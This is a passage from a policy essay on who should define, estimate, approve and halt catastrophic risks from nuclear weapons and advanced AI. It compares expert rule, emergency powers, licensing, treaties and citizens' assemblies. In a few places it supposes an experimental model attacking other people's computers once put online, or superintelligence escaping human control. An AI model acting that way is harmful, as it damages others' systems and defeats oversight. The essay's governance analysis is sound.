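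Dahl's discussion of moral understanding drew on a 1983 letter by the American Catholic bishops and the debate that followed. He listed five questions: whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a country may threaten one to deter an attack, when it may use nuclear weapons, what it may target, and when it should surrender rather than fight on. Knowing how a warhead works does not help anyone answer these questions. Dahl thought specialists might even be worse at it, because some find the questions so disturbing that they avoid thinking about them.

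Specialists have a better claim to know how the world works, but Dahl gave examples of their mistakes. American planners put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would copy them. It did, which made arms control harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both countries go back to single warheads. Dahl chose these examples because they were failures, so they don't show how often specialists are wrong. He also cited a review of research in many fields that found experts' forecasts were little or no better than other people's. That is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of what a rival government will do, but it matters less for a calculation in physics, where experiments can correct the theory.

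Generals and physicists may help to estimate the risks of different nuclear strategies, but even perfect forecasts would not give them any special claim to choose one. Dahl imagines one strategy that offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war but would kill nearly every American if it failed, and another that makes war more likely but less deadly. Suppose the first leaves a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone, and the second a 40 per cent chance of a war that kills a quarter of the population. The expected number of deaths is the same for both, a tenth of the population. Someone who thinks the end of a nation is worse than the sum of its deaths will prefer the second strategy, while someone who most wants to avoid any nuclear war will prefer the first.

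Experts are no more consistent than other people when choosing between risky options. Dahl describes an experiment in which a flu outbreak is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first, but when researchers reword the same options, most choose the second, and experts change their minds about as often as anyone else. This shows only that experts have no advantage here, not that the public chooses well.

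Dahl's last objection is that trusting guardians means giving them authority permanently, whereas people who delegate authority can take it back. In a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, he adds that people may know too little to set the terms on which they delegate. In that case, he argues, they have "alienated" control over their lives, and democratic forms merely hide "a de facto regime of guardianship".

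Defenders of expert regulators can fairly reply that nobody proposes permanent rule by experts. Congress created the commission that licenses American reactors, and can change its standards or abolish it. This argument is weaker for AI developers, who decide how much risk to accept even though no legislature gave them that task.

The argument from expertise supports letting experts estimate a risk and other, independent experts review the estimate. It does not show who should set the tolerable level, give approval or define the risk. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend ordinary risk management for AI but accept that choosing which risks to assess already favours some people's concerns over others'.

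### Are public fears mistakes or values?

One could accept all of Dahl's criticisms and still prefer experts, because the public might make worse decisions. In *Misfearing* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people often fear things that are not very dangerous and neglect things that are. He blames "bounded rationality", the limits on human thinking that make people rely on mental short cuts. One short cut is to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which leads people to overestimate the risk of tornadoes, which make the news, and underestimate the risk of diabetes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed giving more authority over risk to experts who are insulated from politics.

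Sunstein's theory implies that people will worry too little about human extinction, because they judge risks by examples and nobody can remember a human extinction. Films about killer machines may supply examples, though, so people could also worry too much. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect the public to fear catastrophe more than experts do.

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a review of Sunstein's book, explains public fears differently. It argues that people tend to accept evidence that fits their view of a good society, a tendency it calls cultural cognition. Someone who admires markets and established authority is likely to think industry is safe, while someone who wants more equality and collective control is likely to think it is dangerous. This would explain why opinions about unrelated risks go together. For example, Americans who doubt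 that humans are warming the planet are also more likely to think nuclear power is safe and to oppose gun control.

Kahan and other researchers later tested the idea by asking people to interpret a made-up study. In one version, the study tested a skin cream, and participants had to compare rates instead of totals. (If 200 of 300 people who used the cream got better, and 80 of 100 who did not, more users recovered, but at a lower rate.) Fewer than half of the participants got it right, and those who were better with numbers did better whatever their politics. In another version, the same kind of table was about gun control and crime. Liberals usually got the right answer when the table showed that gun control had reduced crime, and conservatives when it showed that crime had increased. Skill with numbers helped people a great deal when the right answer suited their politics, and hardly at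 all when it did not.

The result suggests that better education may not end disputes over risk, and that experts could use their skill to defend what they already believe. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, conclude that worldviews affect the judgements of experts as well as the public, and that anyone committed to democracy must not dismiss the public's judgements as a product of bounded rationality. Sunstein replies that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, partly because people pick up beliefs from those around them.

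I think Sunstein is right about how to estimate a risk. If residents overestimate the chance of a meltdown because they dislike the power company, they are still mistaken, and the government should not raise its estimate out of respect for their worldview. But they may also object to depending on a company they can't control. That is a legitimate reason to want a stricter limit on the risk, so I think Kahan and Slovic are right about how to set the limit.

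Surveys suggest that scientists' worldviews do not usually dominate their conclusions where evidence is plentiful. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 88 per cent of the scientists it surveyed thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. It also found that 87 per cent of the scientists and 50 per cent of the public agreed that human activity is warming the planet. The public was more worried than the scientists about genetically modified food but less worried about climate change.

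Experts on AI agree much less, so the choice of experts largely determines the decision. In a 2023 survey reported in New Humanist, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at well below 1 per cent.

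Sunstein's critics also suggest a different defence of his proposal. *Fear of Democracy*, by Kahan, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil, allows that expert cost-benefit analysis might protect the law from a divisive fight over whose vision of society should prevail. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan called this perhaps the best defence of the book. But this defence favours experts because their technical language conceals a choice between values, not because they make that choice well. The protection would probably end once people noticed what the experts were choosing for them.

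The public's competence to decide also depends on how much time people have to study the issue. The Cambridge review board had four months, and it impressed scientists on both sides of the debate.

### Emergencies, and who sets the deadline

1. Some dangers could kill very many people before an ordinary public process reached a decision.
2. Open debate would take too long, or would help an enemy.
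3. A leader can act in time.
4. Therefore leaders may decide alone.

Some dangers, such as a missile attack, develop quickly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long with AI.

People who say open debate takes too long overlook debate that happens before an emergency. A town council decides in advance what the fire service may do, so the town doesn't need to vote each time a house catches fire. Legislators can likewise settle in advance which emergencies justify which measures. Such agreement is harder to reach on nuclear strategy. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* lists limits on agreeing strategy in advance among the ways nuclear weapons conflict with democracy, along with secrecy and the concentration of power in the executive. Van Buuren argues that these problems are avoidable,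 but that no existing idea of what nuclear strategy requires would make the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy.

Secrecy can also hide a danger from the people exposed to it. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that secrecy made it easier for France to poison thousands of civilians with radiation in its nuclear tests in Polynesia. An open debate could have warned them.

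Whether a decision is too urgent for debate depends on how much risk waiting would add and how much it would remove. Suppose each day of delay adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and the emergency measure itself has a 1 in 100 chance of causing one. If ten days of open review would halve the measure's risk, waiting adds 10 in 10,000 and removes 50 in 10,000, so the leader should wait. If each day of delay instead added a 1 in 100 chance, waiting would be far more dangerous than acting. Leaders who claim an emergency tend to describe the danger of delay and leave out the chance that their plan is wrong.

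The source of the deadline also matters. Washington can't control how long a Russian missile takes to arrive, but President Truman's hurry over the hydrogen bomb came mostly from politics, since no one yet had a workable design. A developer can also create a real emergency, for instance by connecting an experimental model to the internet, where it starts attacking other people's computers. The company should cut the model off at once, but the emergency doesn't entitle it to decide by itself whether to run the next experiment, because that decision isn't urgent.

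In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that emergency powers are dangerous in themselves. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to a crisis by strengthening their own authority and hiding how they use it. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp link it to the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed twelve years later. They also attribute the fall of the Roman Republic and Weimar Germany partly to emergency powers that became normal. They warn that fear of human extinction could justify more extreme measures than any of these.

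Their list leaves out emergencies that ended. Most governments lifted their pandemic restrictions, for example, even though the use of emergency powers reached a record in 2020. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study finding that natural disasters killed more people where leaders used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The powers may have done harm, but officials may also take more powers when a response is already going badly, which weakens the study as evidence of harm.

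Nuclear weapons are the case that best supports them. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) presents the Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry's view that "out of ratio" weapons, which let a few people kill enormous numbers, are essentially ungovernable. Scarry calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that it violates constitutional rights and the deliberation that democracy requires. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up the telephone in his office and cause 70 million deaths within 25 minutes.

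Scarry's example also fits Hobson and Corry's worry that governments may never find a reason to give up emergency powers. An attack could be minutes away for as long as missiles stay on alert, and people would still know how to build dangerous AI after any particular crisis had passed. New Humanist suggests that democratic laws on AI should be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It notes that even the European Union's AI Act, which requires periodic reviews, has no clause that would end it automatically.

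The emergency argument is a good one for a temporary power to stop something, because a mistaken halt is usually easier to undo than a mistaken launch or release. Exceptions include shutting down a system that hospitals depend on and bombing a rival's project to stop it. The argument is much weaker for a power to approve something new, and it does not support letting the person who would gain the power be the only judge of whether there is an emergency.

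### "Others will build it anyway"

1. Other developers will build the technology whatever we do.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. By staying in front, we can make the outcome safer.
4. Therefore we should keep building, and decide for ourselves how to proceed.

Anthropic relied on this kind of reasoning when it weakened its promise to pause. Some scholars of existential risk also assume that dangerous technology is coming anyway. Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless technological development stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Others argue that military and economic competition will almost certainly lead people to develop any technology that gives a large strategic advantage.

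Cremer and Kemp think these writers give up on prohibition too easily. They point to weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to prolong the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned its military use, and research seems to have declined. This disproves the claim that states never give up a technology with military uses. But rainmaking is a modest and unreliable weapon, so the example is weak evidence that states would give up a decisive one.

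A developer who argues that somebody will build the technology anyway also needs to show that it would arrive about as soon. If a rival would take ten years longer, regulators and safety researchers would gain ten years. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and most of them are in the United States, under one government's jurisdiction. When one of these companies says that the others will go ahead, its own work is part of the reason they will. A leading company also shows its rivals what is possible and gives their investors a reason to fund it.

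Developers are poor judges of whether their rivals are less careful. New Humanist describes a trend of AI leaders trusting their own superintelligence to save humanity while expecting a rival's to destroy it. In 2016 Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of wanting "one mind to rule the world", and he now says his own company, xAI, can be trusted with superintelligence. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong. All five may be sincere, so outsiders need evidence other than the companies' opinions of one another.

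Suppose, though, that one developer really is twice as safe as its rival. As an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if the careful developer builds a dangerous system and 10 per cent if the rival does, and the two risks are independent. Whether the careful developer makes the world safer depends on what the rival then does.

| Who builds the system | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
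|---|---|
| Only the rival | 10% |
| Only the careful developer, because the rival gives up | 5% |
| Both, and the rival is no safer than before | 14.5% |
| Both, and the rival copies enough safeguards to halve its own risk | 9.75% |

The argument works well if the careful developer replaces the rival. If both go ahead, the careful developer increases the danger unless it makes the rival much safer, and even halving the rival's risk barely makes up for the risk the careful developer adds. The rival also might not have built the system. If there was only a 40 per cent chance that it would, holding back would leave a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is less than the 5 per cent chance if the careful developer went ahead alone.

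Staying ahead could still be worthwhile, because a leading AI developer might discover safety methods that everyone adopts, or use its lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But it would have to show that these benefits outweigh the danger it adds. Staying ahead also costs money, which the developer earns by releasing products.

Developers' incentives make their judgement of the risk harder to trust. The people who run an AI company would die along with everyone else if humanity went extinct, so they have a strong reason to be careful. But they would also gain much more than most people from success. Someone who might become immensely rich, or be remembered for curing cancer, may accept a 5 per cent chance of death that a farmer in Peru would refuse. Sætra and Danaher list four standard ways for a company to handle a risk: tolerate it, reduce it, end the activity that causes it, or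 transfer it to somebody else. They remark that transferring a risk is attractive to a corporation but doesn't help society as a whole.

If all the premises are true, a careful developer is justified in continuing to work on the technology. The premises also support giving it a role in estimating the risk, since it can study the system before anyone else. But they do not show that it should decide for itself how to proceed. A company can lead in developing the technology while a public body sets the tolerable level of risk and approves each release. A developer who fears careless rivals has a particular reason to want such a body, provided the body has authority over the rivals too.

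### Consent, and the people who cannot give it

1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without giving them a say.
2. A catastrophic technology imposes a grave risk on everyone.
3. Therefore everyone is entitled to a say in whether to accept it.

Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them, so the principle can apply only to grave risks. Anyone who would object to having such a risk imposed on them will find the principle hard to reject. It also has a practical basis in John Stuart Mill's observation, cited by Dahl, that people are safe from harm by others only to the extent that they have the power to protect themselves, and use it.

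If exposure to a grave risk entitles people to a say, their nationality should make no difference, so people abroad are the easiest group to include in principle. They are the hardest to include in practice because no existing body could collect their votes, and many governments that might speak for them were not freely elected. The people of French Polynesia were at least under French rule, whereas a person in Kenya has no vote on a model that a Californian company trains. The principle still implies that a national legislature should not treat its own voters' approval as enough.

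Future generations cannot vote, object or explain what they want. Someone could represent them, but this would again be guardianship, because the representative would claim to know the interests of people who can neither appoint nor dismiss the representative. The guardianship is more modest if the representative can only delay a decision or demand reasons for it. Extinction raises a further difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong people who never exist. A decision-maker who is unsure about that still has a strong reason to avoid extinction, since it would also kill everyone alive.

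Consent cannot mean that each person has a veto. If all eight billion people on Earth were asked, and each had an independent one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,000. A single holdout could block a technology that everyone else wanted, including one that would prevent a different catastrophe. Holdouts could also block a ban if it, too, imposed a grave risk on them. Having a say therefore has to mean something weaker, such as a vote, a representative, or a right to hear the reasons and challenge them. This weakens the argument from consent, because a majority that outvotes a holdout still imposes the risk without that person's consent.

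Banning or delaying a technology can also cause deaths. Bostrom told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock" for a great future, and according to the article it might cure diseases. Suppose a technology would save 10 million lives a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, an expected loss of 80 million lives. If a delay eliminated that risk, it would save more lives than it lost as long as it lasted less than eight years. But if a one-year delay only reduced the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would save an expected 8 million lives and lose 10 million.

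People who give weight to future generations would accept a longer delay, while patients who are dying now might accept none. Both groups are entitled to a say, so requiring consent does not always lead to more caution. The case for a delay also depends largely on how far it would reduce the risk, which is a question for experts.

The argument from consent supports giving ordinary people a say in what counts as a catastrophe and how much risk is tolerable, and a right to review decisions afterwards. The public need not approve every model or experiment, as long as those who do keep to a limit the public helped set. Consent does not, however, justify treating anyone's guess about a probability as an estimate.

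### Would democracy also make better decisions?

Cremer and Kemp argue that democracy would produce safer as well as fairer decisions. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's account of democracy, in which a diverse public shares power equally, discusses the question, and then combines its preferences, for instance by voting.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize the approach that they think dominates research on existential risk. It combines the beliefs that technology should carry people beyond their present biological limits, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most. Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk implies that if people lived sustainably and equally for a billion years without major technological progress, they would have suffered an existential catastrophe, because humanity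 would have missed most of its potential. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and want researchers to study extinction separately from what would make a good future. Their argument about the power to define a risk is strong, but a person can reject that vision of the future and still think that extinction would be terrible.

Their evidence that groups reason well comes partly from mathematical models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse groups of problem-solvers do better than less diverse groups whose members are individually more accurate. Such results depend on their assumptions, as an older theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet illustrates. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each person's chance is 45 per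 cent. A large vote therefore improves on individual judgement only when people are right more often than chance, and nobody knows whether they would be for an unprecedented technology.

Diversity may do more good among the experts themselves. When the first version of the paper came out in 2021, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication because they feared offending the field's main funders. She said she did not know whether that fear was justified. Even so, researchers who worry about funding are less likely to point out an error they all share.

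Cremer and Kemp also describe democracy as a fail-safe. They say that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that voters will not tolerate risks that could kill a large part of the electorate. However, voters' self-interest does not protect people abroad or people not yet born. The United States was a democracy when it bombed Hiroshima and built a nuclear arsenal, though its voters had little say in either. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, and take these complaints as evidence that voters care about catastrophe. But caution about one danger can make another worse, for instance if a country replaces its reactors with coal plants.

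Some critics in the effective altruism movement, which supports much of this research, argue that a majority would rarely vote to fund a risky project or a neglected problem, because a problem is usually neglected when most people don't yet think it important. This is a good objection to voting on research grants, but it does not apply to a vote on whether to accept a risk that researchers have already identified.

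In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, part of a later exchange about climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues recommend feeding assessments of catastrophic risk into open, deliberative democratic methods. Scientists would still estimate the risks, and citizens would discuss what to do about them. Because citizens could not check the estimates themselves, they would need independent experts to tell them when one was wrong.

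## Proposals for dividing authority over advanced AI

Citizens and the experts who advise them can stop a dangerous project only if the law or the developer lets them. Proposals for governing advanced AI differ mainly in how they assign the six powers. Five designs cover most of the range, from leaving companies in charge to banning the most dangerous systems. Their proponents don't always say who would hold each power, so a few cells in this table are inferences.

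| Power | Company with outside audit | Licensing regulator | Government project | International authority | Conditional prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the risk | Company | Legislature | President and security officials | Governments that negotiate the treaty | Lawmakers, who must define what they ban |
| Estimating it | Company staff, checked by auditors | Developers, checked by the regulator | Project scientists | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Scientists generally |
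| Setting the tolerable level | Executives and board | Legislature | President | Negotiators, then a council of states | Scientists and the public, through the two conditions for lifting the ban |
| Approving | Executives | Regulator | President or project director | Authority's officials, for mid-sized training runs | Nobody until both conditions hold |
| Stopping | Executives and board | Regulator | President or project director | Member governments | Governments that enforce the ban |
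| Reviewing | Auditors and a board committee | Courts and legislature | Legislators with clearances | Member states, checking one another | Unassigned |

### Companies in charge, with outsiders watching

The arrangement closest to current practice leaves decisions with the developer and lets outsiders check its work. The best-known recent plan for strengthening it is Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

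*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, objects that such evaluators cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government, because the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown, which suggests that some people inside the industry doubt companies can manage the problem alone.

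Amodei could reply that admitting evaluators was only the first of his proposals, and that a company can do it this month without waiting for a law. That is a good reason to admit them, but the companies would still set the thresholds.

### A regulator that issues licences

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that self-regulation would not be enough. It proposed public safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and a supervisor able to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the most capable models. Developers would assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, and monitor it afterwards.

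A legislature could complete this design by setting the tolerable level of risk itself, for example by forbidding any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so the regulator would have to translate the limit into tests and required safeguards. Developers would submit their evidence, independent testers would try to break the safeguards, and the regulator would grant or refuse the licence.

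Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make very advanced AI share human values. A licence might therefore certify something that no one understands. The best reply is that if the burden of proof is on developers, a regulator who can't tell whether a model meets the limit must refuse to license it. A strict licensing law would then work much like a ban from which developers could win exemptions one model at a time. It would depend on officials who could keep refusing under pressure from companies, investors and ministers, and it would apply only in the country that passed it.

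### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* remains the fullest argument for an AI project run by the American government. Officials would bring the leading researchers and data centres into one secure programme with a single chain of command headed by the president. A looser version would keep the companies private but let the government direct their most sensitive work.

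The officials judging whether the project was safe would also need it to succeed, and secrecy would keep out most of the people able to find their mistakes. Defenders can reply that an elected president has a mandate no company chief executive has, and that members of Congress with security clearances can oversee secret programmes. Such oversight has a mixed record. In 1949, the congressional committee supervising nuclear weapons pushed for the hydrogen bomb harder than most of the government's scientific advisers thought wise.

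### An international authority

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which the two countries could later enlarge.

The draft limits the total number of calculations used to train a model. Developers could train freely up to 10²² calculations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor the run. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴, but people could keep using existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the agreement would have forbidden its training. California's safety law begins to apply only at 10²⁶, a hundred times the draft's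 upper limit.

Governments would check compliance by locating existing AI chips and tracking new ones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and only a few companies make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access, so each country would have to open valuable sites to a rival, as under the Baruch Plan.

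A limit on computing alone would not stay effective for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations using only about 4 × 10²¹ (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵), which is below the level that needs approval. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the inspections. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

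Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could help authoritarian governments because it centralises computing and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, since if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold that power. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance now for protection they might not need until much later.

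Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. Delay could make more intrusive rules necessary. The draft mainly controls training, and once a developer has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments must control its use as well. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, which suggests that developers may already have reached this point in that one area.

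### A ban with two conditions for lifting it

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until two conditions held: most scientists agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supported going ahead. It would not cover ordinary AI tools, which the institute says could help people flourish. By one count, the statement has 71,390 signatures.

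The statement's division of authority is attractive because scientists could keep the ban in place by disputing the technology's safety, and the public could keep it by refusing the risk. But the statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus or the public had accepted the risk. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If that share fell to 15 per cent, people would disagree about whether there was a consensus on safety.

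Public support is no easier to define. A commenter on plex's (2025) forum thread *Statement on Superintelligence* quotes a poll in which 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI without prior proof that it is safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Those figures suggest that developing superhuman AI lacks public support now. They do not show what majority would be enough later, or whether people in every country would have to be asked.

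Critics of a ban fear that it would become permanent and lead to deaths that advanced AI might have prevented. Supporters can reply that extinction, unlike a ban, is irreversible, and that medical research could continue with narrower systems. This reply is stronger if the conditions for lifting the ban can be met, so a law based on the statement would have to name who judges whether they have been met and what evidence would count.

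Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to carry out the prohibition. Their suggested conditions for lifting restrictions include years of success in solving safety problems and an established consensus on methods, but not public support. World leaders would decide whether to lift them. A government that wanted to meet the statement's second condition, public support, would have to add a referendum or some other way for people to refuse.

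### Paying for harm instead of asking permission

Liability law is an alternative to approval in advance. It would let companies build what they liked but make them pay for the damage. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* summarises a Washington Post editorial which argues that AI models are products, and that the threat of ruinous damages should make the companies that build them careful. The editorial also complains that executives who call for a response from all of humanity are asking everyone else to share the blame for their companies' mistakes.

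The advantages of legal liability are that no official has to predict how a technology will fail, and that the company that knows most about it pays for the damage. If an AI system breaks into another firm's computers, for example, the victim can sue, and a court can calculate the cost of the repairs.

Ezra Klein replied in the New York Times that punishing those responsible will not help if AI runs amok. He has a point about the largest harms. No court would be left to award damages after an extinction, and in a smaller disaster a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth 500 billion dollars has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, and a court values each life at 10 million dollars. The damage would be 100 trillion dollars, so the expected harm is 1 trillion. The company's expected loss is only 5 billion, so the law would give it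 one two-hundredth of the incentive it should have.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the company risked. The company would then pay for near misses before a catastrophe left it unable to pay. But a jury would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had been, which is as hard as the estimate a regulator would make beforehand. The first accident might also be the catastrophe itself, in which case courts would have had no smaller harm to penalize.

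### What citizens' assemblies could decide

A citizens' assembly, whose members are drawn by lot and given time to study a question, could say how much harm people are willing to risk before any occurs, whereas a jury judges a company afterwards. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are very well suited to that task and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to working out why a model misbehaved, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. They could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, so that officials can act quickly within them.

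The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 chose its members. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 replies to a survey. Of those who replied, 177 were willing and able to give up four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery that balanced age, sex, education and political views. The 177 volunteers were only about 2.5 per cent of the people invited, and they were more educated and slightly less right-wing than the survey's respondents. The lottery partly corrected these differences.

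The 40 members heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues, and agreed on 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, a task force against cybercrime, and a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs. None set a tolerable level of catastrophic risk, although 63 per cent of the survey's respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The closest was a general call to limit AI's power to make decisions by itself.

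The choice of experts may have affected this. A professor from the EPFL AI Center, which helped pay for the event, gave the introductory lecture. Members left with a more favourable view of AI, and one proposal was for lasting research funding, with EPFL among the possible recipients. However, members rated the organisers as highly neutral, and a better understanding of AI could also explain the change in their views. Still, an assembly asked to set a safety limit should hear from experts chosen independently of AI developers and laboratories.

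The organisers describe the Swiss proposals as a basis for further discussion and report no change in policy. A Belgian panel of 60 people in 2024 also had difficulty influencing policy. It produced nine messages that Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes as a general direction, not specific measures. The Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* reported that some gap remained between the citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act. EU governments had given the act their final approval before members presented their conclusions on 25 May. The prime minister thanked the members and promised that politicians would continue the work, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*.

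In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked a panel of randomly selected residents the narrower question of how its own government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the panel had 29 members, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40. Over three weekends, the panel considered more than 50 recommendations and approved 35, on subjects such as privacy, transparency and human oversight. Councilmembers said in July that they would consider putting the approved recommendations into law. The county can act on this advice because it controls how its own government uses AI, whereas a Swiss or Belgian panel has no authority over what a Californian company builds.

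Several proposals would give citizens' assemblies a larger role. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI in June 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent one for Britain. Landemore and Tang want an assembly drawn from all of humanity, independent of companies and governments, to help each side trust that the others are slowing down too. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes a process in as many countries as possible, ideally combined with local referendums, but admits there may not be time.

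*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using federal contracts to give a citizens' assembly some influence over AI developers without creating a new regulator. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, and companies would have to train their models to follow one of them to be eligible for certain federal contracts. The government could in principle use the same method to require contractors to meet a safety threshold, but a company that expected superintelligence to make it enormously rich might not care about losing the contracts.

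### One alarming test under five designs

Suppose a developer tests a model during training and finds that it can do nearly all the work of the company's researchers. This exceeds a danger threshold, because the model might help build much more capable successors faster than anyone could check them. A rival is three months behind, and the test may be wrong.

| Design | Who learns of it | Who can halt work within a day | Who can lift the halt | Who answers for an error |
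|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with outside audit | Executives, then evaluators and the board | Executives | The same executives | The company, to investors and courts |
| Licensing regulator | The regulator, if the law requires immediate reports | Developer or regulator | Regulator, after new tests | Regulator, to the legislature and courts; developer, if it hid evidence |
| Government project | Project director and security officials | Director or president | President | President, to voters, if they find out |
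| International authority | Inspectors, then the council | The government where the work takes place | The council | Each government, to its own people |
| Conditional prohibition | The enforcement agency, if developers must report | That agency, if the ban covers the model | Nobody until both conditions hold | The agency and the legislators who wrote the ban |

If the company decides for itself, its three-month lead gives it a reason to doubt the test. Under its current policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor has such a model and weak safety measures. Evaluators inside both companies might know that the rival was about to reach the same point, but confidentiality rules could prevent them from telling either company.

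A licensing regulator could stop the leading developer and warn a rival three months behind. If both are in the same country, the leader need not lose its lead, because the rival will face the same limit when it reaches that point. If the rival is abroad, the leader will ask the legislature to relax the limit. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone halted development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

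In a government project, the rival would probably be another country. A three-month lead is much closer to the lead at which Aschenbrenner would race than to the one at which he would slow down, so the president would hear both the warning and a strong argument for ignoring it.

The draft treaty would prohibit training a model on the scale of today's frontier models, so any warning would have to come from a smaller, monitored training run that produced an unexpectedly capable model. Inspectors would report the run, and the host government would shut it down. The host's rival would also be under inspection, so stopping would not give it the lead. But the other members might suspect that the host had secretly kept a copy of the model, and explaining how the model became so capable could teach them to build one.

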